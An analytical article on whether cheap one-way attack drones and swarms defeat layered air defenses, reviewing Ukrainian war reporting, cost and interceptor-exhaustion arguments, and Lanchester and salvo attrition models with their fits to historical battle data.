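# Cheap Drone Swarms Against Layered Air Defenses: Attrition Models, Cost Ratios and War Data

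## What swarms and layered defenses are, and what is claimed about them

An air defense uses sensors and weapons to find and destroy hostile aircraft and missiles before they reach their targets. Militaries arrange it in layers because a weapon that suits one threat is wasted on another or cannot reach it. Long-range missiles form the outer layer; those of the American Patriot system can stop ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. Medium-range missiles such as the German IRIS-T cover a smaller area inside it. Closer in are shoulder-fired missiles, then guns, from radar-directed cannon to machine guns on pickup trucks, and more recently interceptor drones, which are small, cheap drones built to destroy other drones in flight. Jammers drown out the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate, or the radio link to its pilot. An attacker must pass each of these in turn, and designers hope each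 layer will stop what the last one missed.

One-way attack drones have put this arrangement in doubt. These are uncrewed aircraft that carry a warhead and destroy themselves when they strike. The main example is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia builds in its own version, the Geran. *Ukraine’s Drone War*, a 2026 study by Kasapoğlu for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the price of one at $20,000 to $30,000. A cruise missile flies faster and carries a heavier warhead, but costs far more. In May 2026, according to the same study, Russia sent a record of more than 8,000 attack drones and decoys at Ukrainian cities, about twice as many as in May 2025. Decoys are drones with little or no warhead, sent to draw defensive fire. Because attack drones are cheap and Russia can launch so many, military commentators often argue that layered air defense is becoming obsolete.

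Kill probability is the chance that one defensive shot destroys or disables its target. It depends on the target and the weather as much as on the weapon. The same gun may do well against a slow propeller drone on a clear night and badly against a jet-powered one in cloud. Engagement capacity is the number of targets a defense can fire on during one raid. Time limits it as much as ammunition does, because a radar can track only so many targets at once, launchers need reloading, and each drone is within a gun's range only briefly.

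Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town's defenses can fire on 20 drones while a raid passes over, and that they destroy nine of every ten they fire on. If 20 drones come, two get through. Those two are called leakers, and the leakage rate is leakers as a share of the weapons launched, here 10 percent. If 50 come, the defenses still destroy 18, but they miss two and never fire on the other 30, so 32 get through. The raid has saturated the defenses, and leakage rises to 64 percent even though they are as accurate as before.

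Magazine depth is the number of interceptors a defender can fire before resupply. Saturation happens within an hour, whereas a shortage of interceptors develops over weeks. A defense may cope with several raids in a row before running out.

### Mass raids and swarms

News reports often call several hundred Geran drones launched in one night a swarm. Whether they are one depends on the definition, and official definitions can be loose. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a short primer from GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, defines a swarm as at least three drones that perform a mission cooperatively with limited need for human attention. But it also lists predefined flight paths as a way of controlling a swarm and aerial light shows as an application, and on that reading almost any well-timed launch qualifies.

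Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian military news site, makes a more useful distinction based on coordination. A hundred drones flying preset routes at the same time are a large salvo. They come close to being a swarm when they exchange information, divide up the remaining targets after losses and change their behavior as a group. Drones that follow a synchronized plan set before takeoff, without communicating, fall in between, though they can look just like a swarm from the ground. Below, "mass raid" means many drones launched together, each with its own route or pilot, and "swarm" means drones that coordinate with one another and adjust as a group, with little or no human control.

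When a gun crew destroys one drone of a mass raid, that drone's target is safe for the night, but in a swarm a surviving drone may take over the target. Mathematical models that let attackers pick new targets after losses therefore describe swarms, and their results do not apply to raids in which every drone keeps to its own course.

By the strict definition, the large raids seen up to late 2026 were mass raids rather than swarms. Militarnyi finds no public evidence of hundreds of Shaheds reassigning targets or reorganizing an attack in flight, and concludes that neither side has yet swarmed at scale. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defense institute, similarly says that what people call swarms today is mostly one operator running several machines, and that even this has not appeared on any meaningful scale in Ukraine.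 Demonstrations are well ahead of combat use. RUSI notes that an F-18 fighter released 100 small Perdix drones in a 2016 trial.

The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, including a design in which one large drone would direct up to ten small ones and reassign their tasks in flight. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found no verifiable evidence that anyone had fielded this design, and Ukrainian soldiers whom CSIS interviewed could not confirm its use. Since Russia readily sends half-finished systems into battle, the swarm probably never got past the design stage.

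Sources disagree on whether Operation Spiderweb was a swarm attack. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones at bomber bases from positions deep inside Russia. Human pilots steered them remotely, and if the signal lagged or failed, onboard software trained on images of bombers took over. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* treats this ability to find a target without continuous steering as what separates a swarm from a mass launch. Militarnyi disagrees because the drones did not act as a collective, and it attributes the operation's ingenuity to eighteen months of planning. Militarnyi's argument is stronger, because software that recognizes bombers makes each drone autonomous but does not make the drones coordinate with one another.

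### What the drones now do for themselves

Autonomy comes in separate functions, and they have advanced at very different rates.

Navigation is the oldest of these. A basic Geran flies a programmed route to fixed coordinates, mostly by satellite signals, so jamming works against it. In October 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defense adviser, warned that Russia had begun to equip Gerans to steer by comparing the ground below with stored map images (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). Satellite jamming matters less against such a drone, but the drone is no better at choosing what to hit.

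Some of the newest Gerans are less autonomous than the old ones. Russia fits them with cameras and mesh radios, which pass a signal from one aircraft to the next so a distant pilot can watch live video and steer. Moroziuk (2026), in *Very difficult to defeat*, describes a strike on a Kyiv business center in which, by Beskrestnov's account, one jet-powered drone hit the building while a second circled nearly three kilometers up, relaying the signal and filming. Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026) reports that such networks have extended Russian operators' control to 175 kilometers. A swarm also needs a network, but the network on these drones lets a person fly them.

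Both sides have automated terminal guidance, the steering in the last stretch of flight, more widely than any other function. An operator picks a target on the video feed, the onboard computer stores its appearance, and the drone keeps flying at it even if jamming cuts the link. CSIS reports that every mass-produced variant of the Molniya, a Russian strike drone of foam and plywood with a starting price of around $300, now has a basic version of this guidance, and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone. The software tracks contrast and motion and cannot distinguish a tank from a truck. It can also lose its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Lancet, a costlier Russian drone, that locked onto an armored vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Price has also limited adoption.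 In the podcast *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (2026), Bateman and Feldstein discussed a count from a year earlier of roughly 10,000 AI-enabled drones among 2.4 million in use. Feldstein, a scholar of war and technology, said that a reliable lock could double the cost of a $400 drone.

A small number of drones used in combat have target recognition, meaning that the drone itself selects what to strike. The best evidence comes from recovered drones. CSIS describes the V2U, a Russian drone with a camera and an Nvidia computer that runs image-recognition software. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in mid-2025 had modems. Those recovered in October and November had none, so no operator could have chosen their targets in flight. Investigators drew the same inference after a Molniya killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes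 reporting by The New York Times, says that the drone came in a group of about six, none of which had an antenna or sent a radio signal, and that code from the onboard computer showed what kinds of objects it had been trained to attack. An operator had apparently assigned the gas station and left the drone to find the propane tanks. According to The Insider, it failed to steer around a building and exploded nearby without reaching them.

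Most of this account comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in it, although the reporters photographed the computers inside two similar wrecks. Ukraine has been running its own tests in Crimea. An earlier Ukrainian trial near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, in which drones reportedly killed soldiers without human oversight, remains unconfirmed (Small Wars Journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, 2026). In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks it is plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on one battlefield within a few years, but she does not think this has happened yet.

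The evidence is thinnest for coordination, the function that would turn a raid into a swarm. V2Us have flown in groups of six or seven with colored markings on their wings, and the group has scattered and re-formed after losing a member. CSIS suspects that the drones recognize one another by the markings, but says this is an inference. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, report that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 Ukrainian combat missions since April 2024. The software helps work out which drone is best placed to continue a mission, and an operator confirms the target. Fink and Westlake help develop the software, and their total does not separate out missions in which several drones acted together. Militarnyi puts Ukraine's coordinated groups at three to twenty-five drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published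 in November, describes a more modest system for cargo drones, in which software routes the group and prevents collisions, and the operator flies each drone by hand in the last few minutes.

### Four claims inside one slogan

The statement that drones have made air defense obsolete combines at least four claims: drones evade detection, saturate defenses, cost more to stop than to send, and exhaust the defender's stock of interceptors. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a defense that detects every drone can still run out of interceptors, and a defender with plenty of interceptors may still be unable to afford using them. Kasapoğlu makes a version of all four claims but denies that the war marks the end of air defense. Feldstein thinks the costs are unsustainable and compares drones to gunpowder, which made old fortifications useless until engineers built better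 ones.

Kasapoğlu argues that ground-based defenses on both sides struggle with drones, and cites repeated Ukrainian strikes as far as Moscow. These strikes are weak evidence that drones evade detection, because the defenders may have tracked them all the way and missed, or had nothing free to fire. Some developers expect detection to get easier. The Ukrainian drone maker Yaroslav Azhnyuk told the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a computer-guided system can see a target sooner than a human can. Controlled tests of sensors and weapons are better evidence about evasion than wartime interception figures, which record how many drones got through but rarely why.

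The claim that swarms can saturate defenses has the widest support. In *Countering the Swarm*, a Center for a New American Security report quoted by Breaking Defense, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) warn that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm American forces and cause the United States to lose a war over Taiwan. Others doubt that numbers alone are enough. RUSI cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones, and blames a lack of planning software. Attrition models and computer simulations can predict the raid size at which a defense should fail. War data can test that prediction, because the share of drones that get through should rise steeply beyond that size. If the share stays flat as raids grow, either the defense has grown too or no raid has yet saturated it.

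The best-known claim is about cost. Feldstein describes missiles worth $500,000 or $1 million fired at drones worth $20,000 or $30,000, and says, "No one can sustain it." Kasapoğlu's prices run from about $450,000 for an IRIS-T missile to $3.7 million for the most advanced Patriot interceptor, or 15 to 185 times the price of such a drone. Those ratios apply only when defenders fire missiles, and guns, jammers and interceptor drones exist partly so that defenders can avoid using them. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, expects autonomous weapons to be cheaper for the defender, because a defensive weapon does not have to travel and can wait on ground its owner knows. Settling whether drones give attackers a cost advantage requires prices, records of which weapon destroyed which drone, and trials of the cheaper alternatives.

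Exhaustion is a separate problem from cost, because even a rich defender can run out of missiles faster than factories can replace them. Kasapoğlu holds that Moscow launches massed salvos partly to use up Ukraine's limited supply of Western interceptors, and Pettyjohn and Campbell call for "deep magazines" of counter-drone weapons to guard against such shortages. The U.S. Army's *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* rates current air defense systems inadequate against small drones, but proposes to fix much of the problem with better software for sensors and guns that units already have, which would save missiles. Azhnyuk thought Ukraine could have thousands of automated interceptor systems in place by the end of 2026. The useful evidence on exhaustion is how many interceptors a campaign uses each month compared with how many the factories deliver. Governments keep their stock levels secret, so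 outsiders mostly have to infer shortages from what defenders stop shooting at.

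## Lanchester's laws and the value of numbers

Military mathematicians have long asked whether many cheap weapons can beat a few good ones. They usually start with equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1914 to show why a modern army should concentrate its forces. He reasoned that soldiers in ancient battles fought a series of duels, so extra men waiting behind the line did little to change the rate at which each side lost soldiers. Men with rifles can fire at one target from many places, so extra numbers count for more. M. Osipov published similar equations in Russia in 1915. Analysts now apply such equations to drones, and the result depends heavily on which version they choose.

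### Aimed fire and the square law

Let x and y be the number of units each side has left. Let a be the rate at which one y unit destroys x units, and b the rate at which one x unit destroys y units. If every unit can always see and aim at an enemy, a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are firing at it:

dx/dt = −ay

dy/dt = −bx

The quantity bx² − ay² determines the winner. Its rate of change is 2bx(dx/dt) − 2ay(dy/dt). Substituting the two equations gives −2abxy + 2abxy = 0, so the quantity stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, y runs out first and x wins. Under this square law, a side's strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number.

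Suppose x has 300 cheap units and y has 100 expensive ones. The two sides are equal in strength when b × 300² = a × 100², or a = 9b, so each expensive unit must be nine times as effective as a cheap one. Effectiveness includes toughness as well as firepower, so a unit three times as deadly and three times as hard to destroy would be enough.

*Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields* (Slavík and Švigler, 2026) also derives the number of survivors. If the cheap side brings 600 units instead of 300, it wins and keeps about 520, so doubling the force cuts its losses from 300 to about 80. If the 300 cheap units instead fight as two groups of 150, one after the other, the expensive side beats both and still has about 71 of its 100 units.

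### Area fire and the linear law

Artillery crews often cannot see individual targets and fire into the area where they believe the enemy to be. How many they hit then depends on how many enemies are in that area as well as on how many guns are firing:

dx/dt = −axy

dy/dt = −bxy

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dx/dy = a/b. Side x loses a units for every b units that y loses, however large the two forces are, and bx − ay stays constant. This is the linear law, under which a force's strength is proportional to its size rather than to the square of its size. The 300 cheap units now match 100 units that are only three times as effective. Sending more units also doesn't reduce losses. If 600 cheap units fight those 100, the cheap side wins but still loses 300, because the exchange rate is fixed.

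Seymour Deitchman, an American defense analyst, combined the two kinds of fire in a 1962 model of guerrilla war. A hidden force x aims at a force y in the open, while y can only fire into the area where it thinks x is. Then dy/dt = −bx and dx/dt = −axy, so bx − ay²/2 stays constant. The exposed side benefits from having its numbers squared while the hidden side's are not, but in practice a is tiny because most of the exposed side's fire hits nothing, which reduces this advantage.

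### What a lower price buys

These laws also show how much effectiveness a buyer can give up for a lower price. A side with budget M and unit price p buys M/p units. Under the square law, its strength is bM²/p², where b is the effectiveness of each unit, so a k-fold price cut offsets a k²-fold loss of effectiveness. Under the linear law, its strength is bM/p, so the same price cut offsets only a k-fold loss.

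A $10 million budget buys 100 weapons at $100,000 each or 1,000 at $10,000 each. If the square law holds, the larger force matches the smaller one when each cheap weapon is one-hundredth as effective as the expensive one. If the linear law holds, each must be one-tenth as effective. An enthusiast who assumes the square law and a skeptic who assumes the linear law could therefore agree on every price and test result and still disagree tenfold about what a cheap weapon is worth.

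The relevant price includes the crew, transport and launcher needed to use the weapon. If those cost another $10,000 per unit in both cases, the full price falls from $110,000 to $20,000, a 5.5-fold cut. Under the square law, that offsets a 30-fold loss of effectiveness, compared with a 100-fold loss for the 10-fold cut in the price of the weapon alone.

### Davis and the "mass effect"

Davis (2025), a U.S. Army special operations colonel, gives the fullest argument connecting these laws to cheap drones in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*. He notes that a GPS receiver costs 0.13 percent of what one cost in 1980, and argues that as sensors and computers became cheap, armies bought far more of them and found new uses for them. An army still needs mass to take and hold ground, but a large formation within range of cheap drones sets off more sensors and draws more strikes, so its mass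 gets soldiers killed. Davis calls this the "mass effect". He concludes that troops must disperse, gather briefly to take an objective and then disperse again.

Davis applies Lanchester's laws only to the short period when troops close on an objective, after one side has suppressed the other's drones and sensors. He classes drones as salvo weapons rather than continuous fire, and models them with equations by the naval officer Wayne Hughes, which treat an exchange of missiles as a single pulse.

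Neither law implies that massing puts each soldier at greater risk. Suppose a force is already strong enough to win a battle fought to the end, and its commander adds more soldiers. Under the square law it loses fewer soldiers in total, and under the linear law it loses the same number out of a larger force, so each soldier's risk falls either way. Massing raises the risk per soldier only if the enemy's fire becomes more effective as the formation grows, for instance because a battalion is easier to find than a squad. That is plausible, but it is an additional assumption, which Davis illustrates but does not measure.

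Davis also identifies Lanchester's formulas as the source of the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. The formulas produce that ratio only if each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker. If all units are equally effective, the larger side wins under the square law.

In one calculation, Davis follows the linear law without naming it. For the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, an army can build more than 130 first-person-view drones, small strike drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Even if only one in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 times the effect. Multiplying numbers by success rate is the right method for weapons that explode once. Squaring the 130 before applying the success rate would give an advantage of 1,690 to one. His figure favors the missile by assuming that every Javelin hits, but it also favors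 the drones by leaving out crew costs, although he says elsewhere that drones need handlers and maintainers.

### Why a drone raid does not follow the square law

Lanchester's aimed-fire equations describe two sides shooting at each other, but one-way attack drones do not shoot at the guns defending a city, so the number of guns, y, stays constant. If the gunners always have a drone in view, the number of drones, x, follows dx/dt = −ay, and the guns destroy ayT drones in T minutes whether the raid is large or small. Once a raid is bigger than that, every additional drone gets through. If the gunners have to search for drones, they find them faster when there are more of them, so dx/dt = −axy. The raid then shrinks by the same proportion every minute, and the same share gets through whatever its size. Neither version follows Lanchester's square law. *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension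 of Lanchester's laws* (Randow, Allaire and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out return fire by the attackers when it extends the equations to cover distance and movement.

An attacker could aim some drones at the guns, which would also reduce y, the number of guns. But under the square law, numbers help because survivors keep firing, and a one-way drone strikes only once. If 30 drones reach the guns and each has a one-in-three chance of destroying one, the defense loses about ten guns, but the attacker must send more drones to exploit the gap.

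Interceptor drones that ram their targets are also single-use. Randow and colleagues account for this with a factor for the number of interceptors used per attacker destroyed. Without the guns and the geography, their equations reduce to the linear law. At two interceptors per kill, stopping 300 drones takes 600 interceptors, whether the drones arrive together or in groups. The linear law can hold even when both sides aim carefully, because each kill uses up the weapon that made it.

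The square law also assumes that every unit can fire on any enemy throughout the battle. A gun outside one town cannot reach a drone approaching another, and in a mass raid each drone follows its own route, so a battle of hundreds against hundreds is really many small ones. Land battles have the same limit. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, notes that American troops who spent the first four days on Iwo Jima fighting in the south could not have helped in the north, because the front there had no room for them. Davis agrees that concentration stops helping once additional forces no longer fit.

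Aimed fire on both sides better describes drone crews at the front. A crew survives its own attacks and launches again, so the model should count crews rather than drones. But the crews are often hidden while their targets are in the open, as in Deitchman's model. Davis estimates that one operator flying one drone at a time can attack an American M1A2 tank six times before the tank gets close enough to fire back, so the tank's effectiveness against the operator is zero until then.

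### Fitting the laws to real battles

Few battles have left records good enough to test these laws. Starting and final totals for each side can fit either law, so a test requires daily strength and losses for both sides. The usual test makes a side's losses proportional to the enemy's numbers raised to the power p, multiplied by its own numbers raised to the power q. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law has both equal to 1. In the logarithmic law, p = 0 and q = 1, so losses depend only on a side's own size, as they might in an army losing men mainly to disease.

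The most favorable case is Iwo Jima, where the American analyst J. H. Engel fitted the square law in 1954 and judged the match by eye. Stymfal repeated the work and found an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The linear law reached 0.90 and the logarithmic law 0.94, and a wide range of other exponents passed 0.99. The scores are high partly because he compared the number of American troops still in action each day, a total that changes gradually and that many smooth curves can follow closely. Nobody has daily figures for the Japanese, so the fit used only their starting strength and near-total destruction. When Stymfal calculated Japanese effectiveness separately for each day, it varied widely and drifted downward, although Lanchester had assumed it was constant.

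Two databases made stricter tests possible, one covering the Ardennes campaign of December 1944 and January 1945 and the other the southern part of the Battle of Kursk in July 1943. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, combined soldiers, tanks, armored carriers and artillery into one measure of strength, counting a tank as 20 soldiers and an artillery piece as 40. He then searched a grid of parameter values for the closest match to the recorded losses. Using ten days of fighting, he found that the linear law fitted.

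Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties and estimated the model's parameters by regression. He found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. According to Stymfal, his best match had p = 0 and q = 3, meaning that a side's losses rose with the cube of its own numbers and did not depend on the enemy's numbers.

Lucas and Turkes (2004) explain in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* why these studies disagreed. Many combinations of exponents fit the data about equally well, so small differences in method can produce very different best fits. None of the basic laws fitted either battle well, and none consistently fitted better than the others.

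Lanchester's equations fit the Kursk data better when Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, separated the units fighting each day from those present but not fighting. The table gives his R² for daily losses over 14 days, using Bracken's weights for tanks and guns.

| Units included | Linear law | Square law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
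| All combat units | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Units in contact with the enemy | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Units actually fighting | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

The negative value means that guessing the average loss every day would have been more accurate than using the square law. Dinges then searched for better weights and raised the linear law's score to 0.62, but only by counting a tank as equal to one soldier, so it is hard to believe that the equation captured how the battle worked. The improvement in the bottom row does support Lanchester's assumption that the forces in his equations can engage each other.

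Dinges and Lucas later divided Kursk into four phases, including withdrawal and attacks on prepared defenses, with separate coefficients for each. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that R² then rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. A model that used only the average daily loss in each phase also reached 0.8, so most of the improvement came from knowing the phase of the battle, and knowing how many soldiers each side had added very little.

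Pincombe and colleagues also found that, over most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting. When they multiplied the tonnage fired each day by the number of Soviet soldiers, the product correlated at 0.89 with Soviet losses. Lanchester's equations use the number of shooters as a stand-in for the number of shots, which was a poor substitute at Kursk. Drones are themselves the ammunition, so launches per night are probably a better guide to damage than fleet size. Kursk is only one battle, and a correlation over a few days is limited evidence.

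Pincombe and colleagues conclude that more than ninety years of work and over 700 theoretical developments had not validated Lanchester's laws for complex land battles. The Dupuy Institute, which helped build the Kursk database, describes the tests on both campaigns in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) and reports that "they failed."

### Using the laws to forecast

All these fits use coefficients chosen after the battle, when the losses were known, but a forecaster has to supply them beforehand. Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* that a Lanchester coefficient also has to include the effects of command and maneuver, which makes it hard to estimate in advance. Small errors matter a great deal when the sides are closely matched. In the example of 300 cheap units against 100 expensive ones, suppose analysts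 know only that an expensive unit is between six and twelve times as effective. The cheap side wins with about 173 units left if the figure is six, but the expensive side wins with half its force intact if it is twelve.

The choice among the basic laws matters for predicting what happens when numbers change, which is the main question about cheap drones. Lucas and Turkes conclude that the choice does not matter, because with the right coefficients each law gives about the same result, but that holds only for describing a battle that has already happened. Suppose a defense destroys 90 of 100 drones. Its gunners may have always had a target in view and run out of time, or they may have had to search for targets and found nine in ten. Each explanation corresponds to a different equation, and both equations fit the raid perfectly. If 300 drones come next, the first defense again destroys 90 and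 lets 210 through, while the second destroys 270 and lets 30 through.

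## Salvo equations and the point at which a defense is overwhelmed

Warships under missile attack, like gunners facing drones, can run out of time because a whole attack can arrive within minutes. Naval analysts derived an equation for this problem long before anyone launched cheap drones by the hundred. It implies that a defense can stop one raid completely and lose everything to a slightly larger one.

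### From streams of shells to pulses

Naval officers had equations for gunfire before Lanchester published his. In 1902 J. V. Chase, a U.S. Navy lieutenant, wrote the aimed-fire equations with an extra term for the number of hits a ship could take. Three years later another American officer, Bradley Fiske, calculated such battles salvo by salvo. In his example, each salvo destroys enemy strength equal to a tenth of the firing side's own. A force of 1,000 that fights one of 500 ends with 841, compared with 866 if both sides fire continuously. The two results are close because each salvo does little damage.

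The difference between salvos and continuous fire matters much more when one salvo can wreck a ship. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) uses the example of the 1942 carrier battles, in which one carrier's aircraft could disable about one enemy carrier per attack. If three carriers and two carriers attack each other at the same moment, the larger force disables both opponents but loses two of its own carriers. Under continuous fire it would lose only about three-quarters of one. The smaller force does better with salvos because it attacks at full strength before it suffers any damage.

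By 1944, American fighters and anti-aircraft guns were stopping so many attackers that Hughes could not reproduce the result of that year's one carrier battle without subtracting the attackers they stopped. Missiles later enabled one ship to disable several similar ships. Lanchester's equations assume small, steady losses and have no term for shooting down incoming fire, so Hughes replaced them with a model in which the attack arrives in a single pulse, reduced by what the defenders can stop.

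### The terms of the equation

Suppose that Red has A ships, each firing α accurate missiles, and that Blue has B ships, each able to stop z missiles. The Canadian researcher Armstrong (2005), in *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat*, writes Hughes's equation for Blue's loss in this way:

ΔB = −(αA − zB)/x

ΔB is the change in the number of Blue ships, so it is negative when Blue loses some. The loss must lie between 0 and B, because spare interceptors do not add ships and Blue cannot lose more ships than it has. An equation of the same form gives Red's loss.

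The variable x is staying power, the number of hits needed to put a ship out of action for the rest of the battle. Sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance, but Hughes counts ships put out of action rather than ships sunk, because a ship that cannot fight is no longer a threat.

In a fuller version, Hughes multiplies the two terms in the brackets by factors between 0 and 1. Scouting effectiveness, σ, lowers the number of accurate missiles when the attacker has a poor idea of where the targets are. Defensive readiness, δ, lowers the number of interceptions when the crew is surprised or its radars are off. Blue's loss becomes (σαA − δzB)/x. Hughes adds similar factors for training and electronic decoys. He caps them all at 1 because he thinks crews in combat seldom get full performance from their weapons and never exceed it.

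In *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, Hughes (1995) compares forces using the fractional exchange ratio, which is the share of Blue's ships lost divided by the share of Red's ships lost. Red is winning if the ratio is above 1. Hughes chose this measure because a ship's designers cannot know which battles it will fight. The ratio also shows how much numbers are worth. If Red has twice as many ships, each Blue ship needs twice the striking power, twice the defensive power and twice the staying power to match them. Chase's gunfire equation has no term for defensive power, so it requires doubling only striking power and staying power. Hughes found that numerical superiority was the most consistently advantageous of all the attributes he examined.

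### A raid of 80 and a raid of 96

The simplest drone case uses only the equation for Blue's losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four ships can each stop 20 drones, that four hits disable a ship, and that Blue cannot reach the launch sites. A raid of N drones then disables (N − 80)/4 ships.

The four ships stop all the drones in a raid of 80. If 88 come, eight hit and disable two ships, and if 96 come, 16 hit and disable all four. A 20 percent increase in the size of the raid is therefore enough to go from no hits to every ship disabled, and any drones beyond 96 are wasted.

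Damage begins when N = zB and every ship is disabled when N = (z + x)B, so the raid has to grow by the fraction x/z to get from the first point to the second. Better interceptors raise z, so damage begins at a larger raid size, but a smaller percentage increase then disables every ship. If each ship could stop 40 drones, damage would begin at 160 drones and all four ships would be disabled at 176, an increase of only 10 percent. If each ship could instead take 20 hits, damage would still begin at 80, but disabling all four would take 160 drones.

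A lapse by the defenders has the same effect as a larger raid. At a readiness of 0.9 the ships stop 72 drones, so the raid of 80 that did no damage before now disables two of the four ships, and at a readiness of 0.8 it disables all four.

Hughes calls this instability. He considers a situation stable if the side with more combat power keeps winning when conditions change a little. Stability disappears as the number of hits a salvo can deliver grows relative to the number the target force can absorb. Some of his calculations were so sensitive to their inputs that the results looked chaotic. His student Aristomenis Lalis varied the inputs to look for general rules about which attribute was worth most, but found no clear pattern. Hughes therefore warned against detailed studies of particular ships in particular scenarios until analysts understood the general behavior better. His remedy for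 instability was more ships or tougher ships, since both increase the total number of hits a force can take. He valued staying power because poor scouting and bad tactics hardly affect it, and he thought American warships had too little.

The threshold is so sharp partly because Hughes assumes that nothing gets through until the defenses are saturated, and that every accurate shot hits after that. Real defenses miss some targets even in small raids, and models of layered defenses usually start from those misses. Hughes also assumes that the attack falls evenly on all the ships. If it fell unevenly and the ships could not cover one another, one ship could be overwhelmed while another still had interceptors to spare.

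### Random hits and misses

Armstrong replaced Hughes's fixed numbers with random ones. In his version each missile fired has some probability of being accurate, each attempted interception has some probability of working, and the damage from each hit varies. Suppose a raid has N drones, each with probability p of being on target, and that B ships each make k attempts at interception, each with probability q of success. Before the limits of 0 and B apply, the number of hits has this average and variance:

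average = Np − Bkq

variance = Np(1 − p) + Bkq(1 − q)

Armstrong approximates the result with a normal curve and cuts it off where losses would fall below zero or exceed the number of ships.

In his main example, two identical fleets of six ships fire at each other. Each ship fires an average of four accurate missiles and intercepts an average of two, and two hits disable a ship. In Hughes's version, 24 missiles minus 12 interceptions leaves 12 hits, so each fleet always disables the other. When the results are random, an average of 0.88 ships survive on each side, and a given fleet has a 46 percent chance of at least one survivor. The average is above zero because a salvo with more hits than average can't disable more than six ships, while one with fewer can leave some ships able to fight.

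The fixed and random models differ most when the sides are close in strength. With another set of ships, the fixed model predicts mutual destruction at six against six and certain victory for the larger side at seven against six. In the random model, each side has a 19 percent chance of victory at six against six, and the larger side has a 67 percent chance at seven against six. Armstrong concludes that a stronger force should prefer predictable conditions and a weaker one uncertain conditions, because the weaker force can win only by luck.

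*Effective Attacks In The Salvo Combat Model* (Armstrong, 2006) finds that when a target cannot fire back, its average loss follows an S-shaped curve as the salvo grows. The curve is steepest where the attack destroys half the target on average.

The same method applies to the four ships. Suppose every drone is on target and each ship makes 25 interception attempts, each with an 80 percent chance of success. The ships still stop 80 drones on average, with a standard deviation of four. The third column of the table gives the average loss. The last column covers the case where weather affects every gun at once. In that case, the ships together stop exactly 85 drones on four nights in five and only 60 on the fifth, which is cloudy, so the average is again 80.

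| Drones in the raid | Ships disabled, fixed interceptions | Average, independent luck | Average, shared weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 72 | 0 | under 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 88 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 96 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 104 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Independent luck only slightly smooths the sharp rise in losses that occurs once a raid exceeds the defense's capacity. The smoothing would be even weaker for a larger force, because good and bad luck cancel out over many shots. Sixteen such ships would stop 320 drones on average with a standard deviation of eight, which is 2.5 percent of the average, compared with 5 percent for four ships. Shared weather makes average losses rise much more gradually with raid size, but only because the average combines very different nights. A raid of 80 does no damage on four nights out of five and disables all four ships on the other.

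Armstrong's model performs poorly when a shared cause makes missiles succeed or fail together. *A Verification Study of the Stochastic Salvo Combat Model* (Armstrong, 2011) compared the model with a computer simulation in 486 scenarios, running 50,000 simulated battles for each. In the 162 scenarios where missiles succeeded or failed independently, the model matched the average loss almost exactly and the spread of losses to within about 1 percent. It did well even with two missiles in a salvo.

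In the other 324 scenarios the attacking missiles' results were correlated, as they would be if the attacker aimed the whole salvo in the wrong direction or one countermeasure fooled every missile. The model's average loss was only about 4 percent too low, but its spread of losses was about 29 percent too low, and its 95th percentile, the loss that only one battle in twenty exceeds, was about 17 percent too low. Armstrong's attempted correction made the spread 17 percent too high. These errors are serious for a defender planning for the worst nights. Many of the things that stop drones, including satellite jamming and clear skies, affect a whole raid at once.

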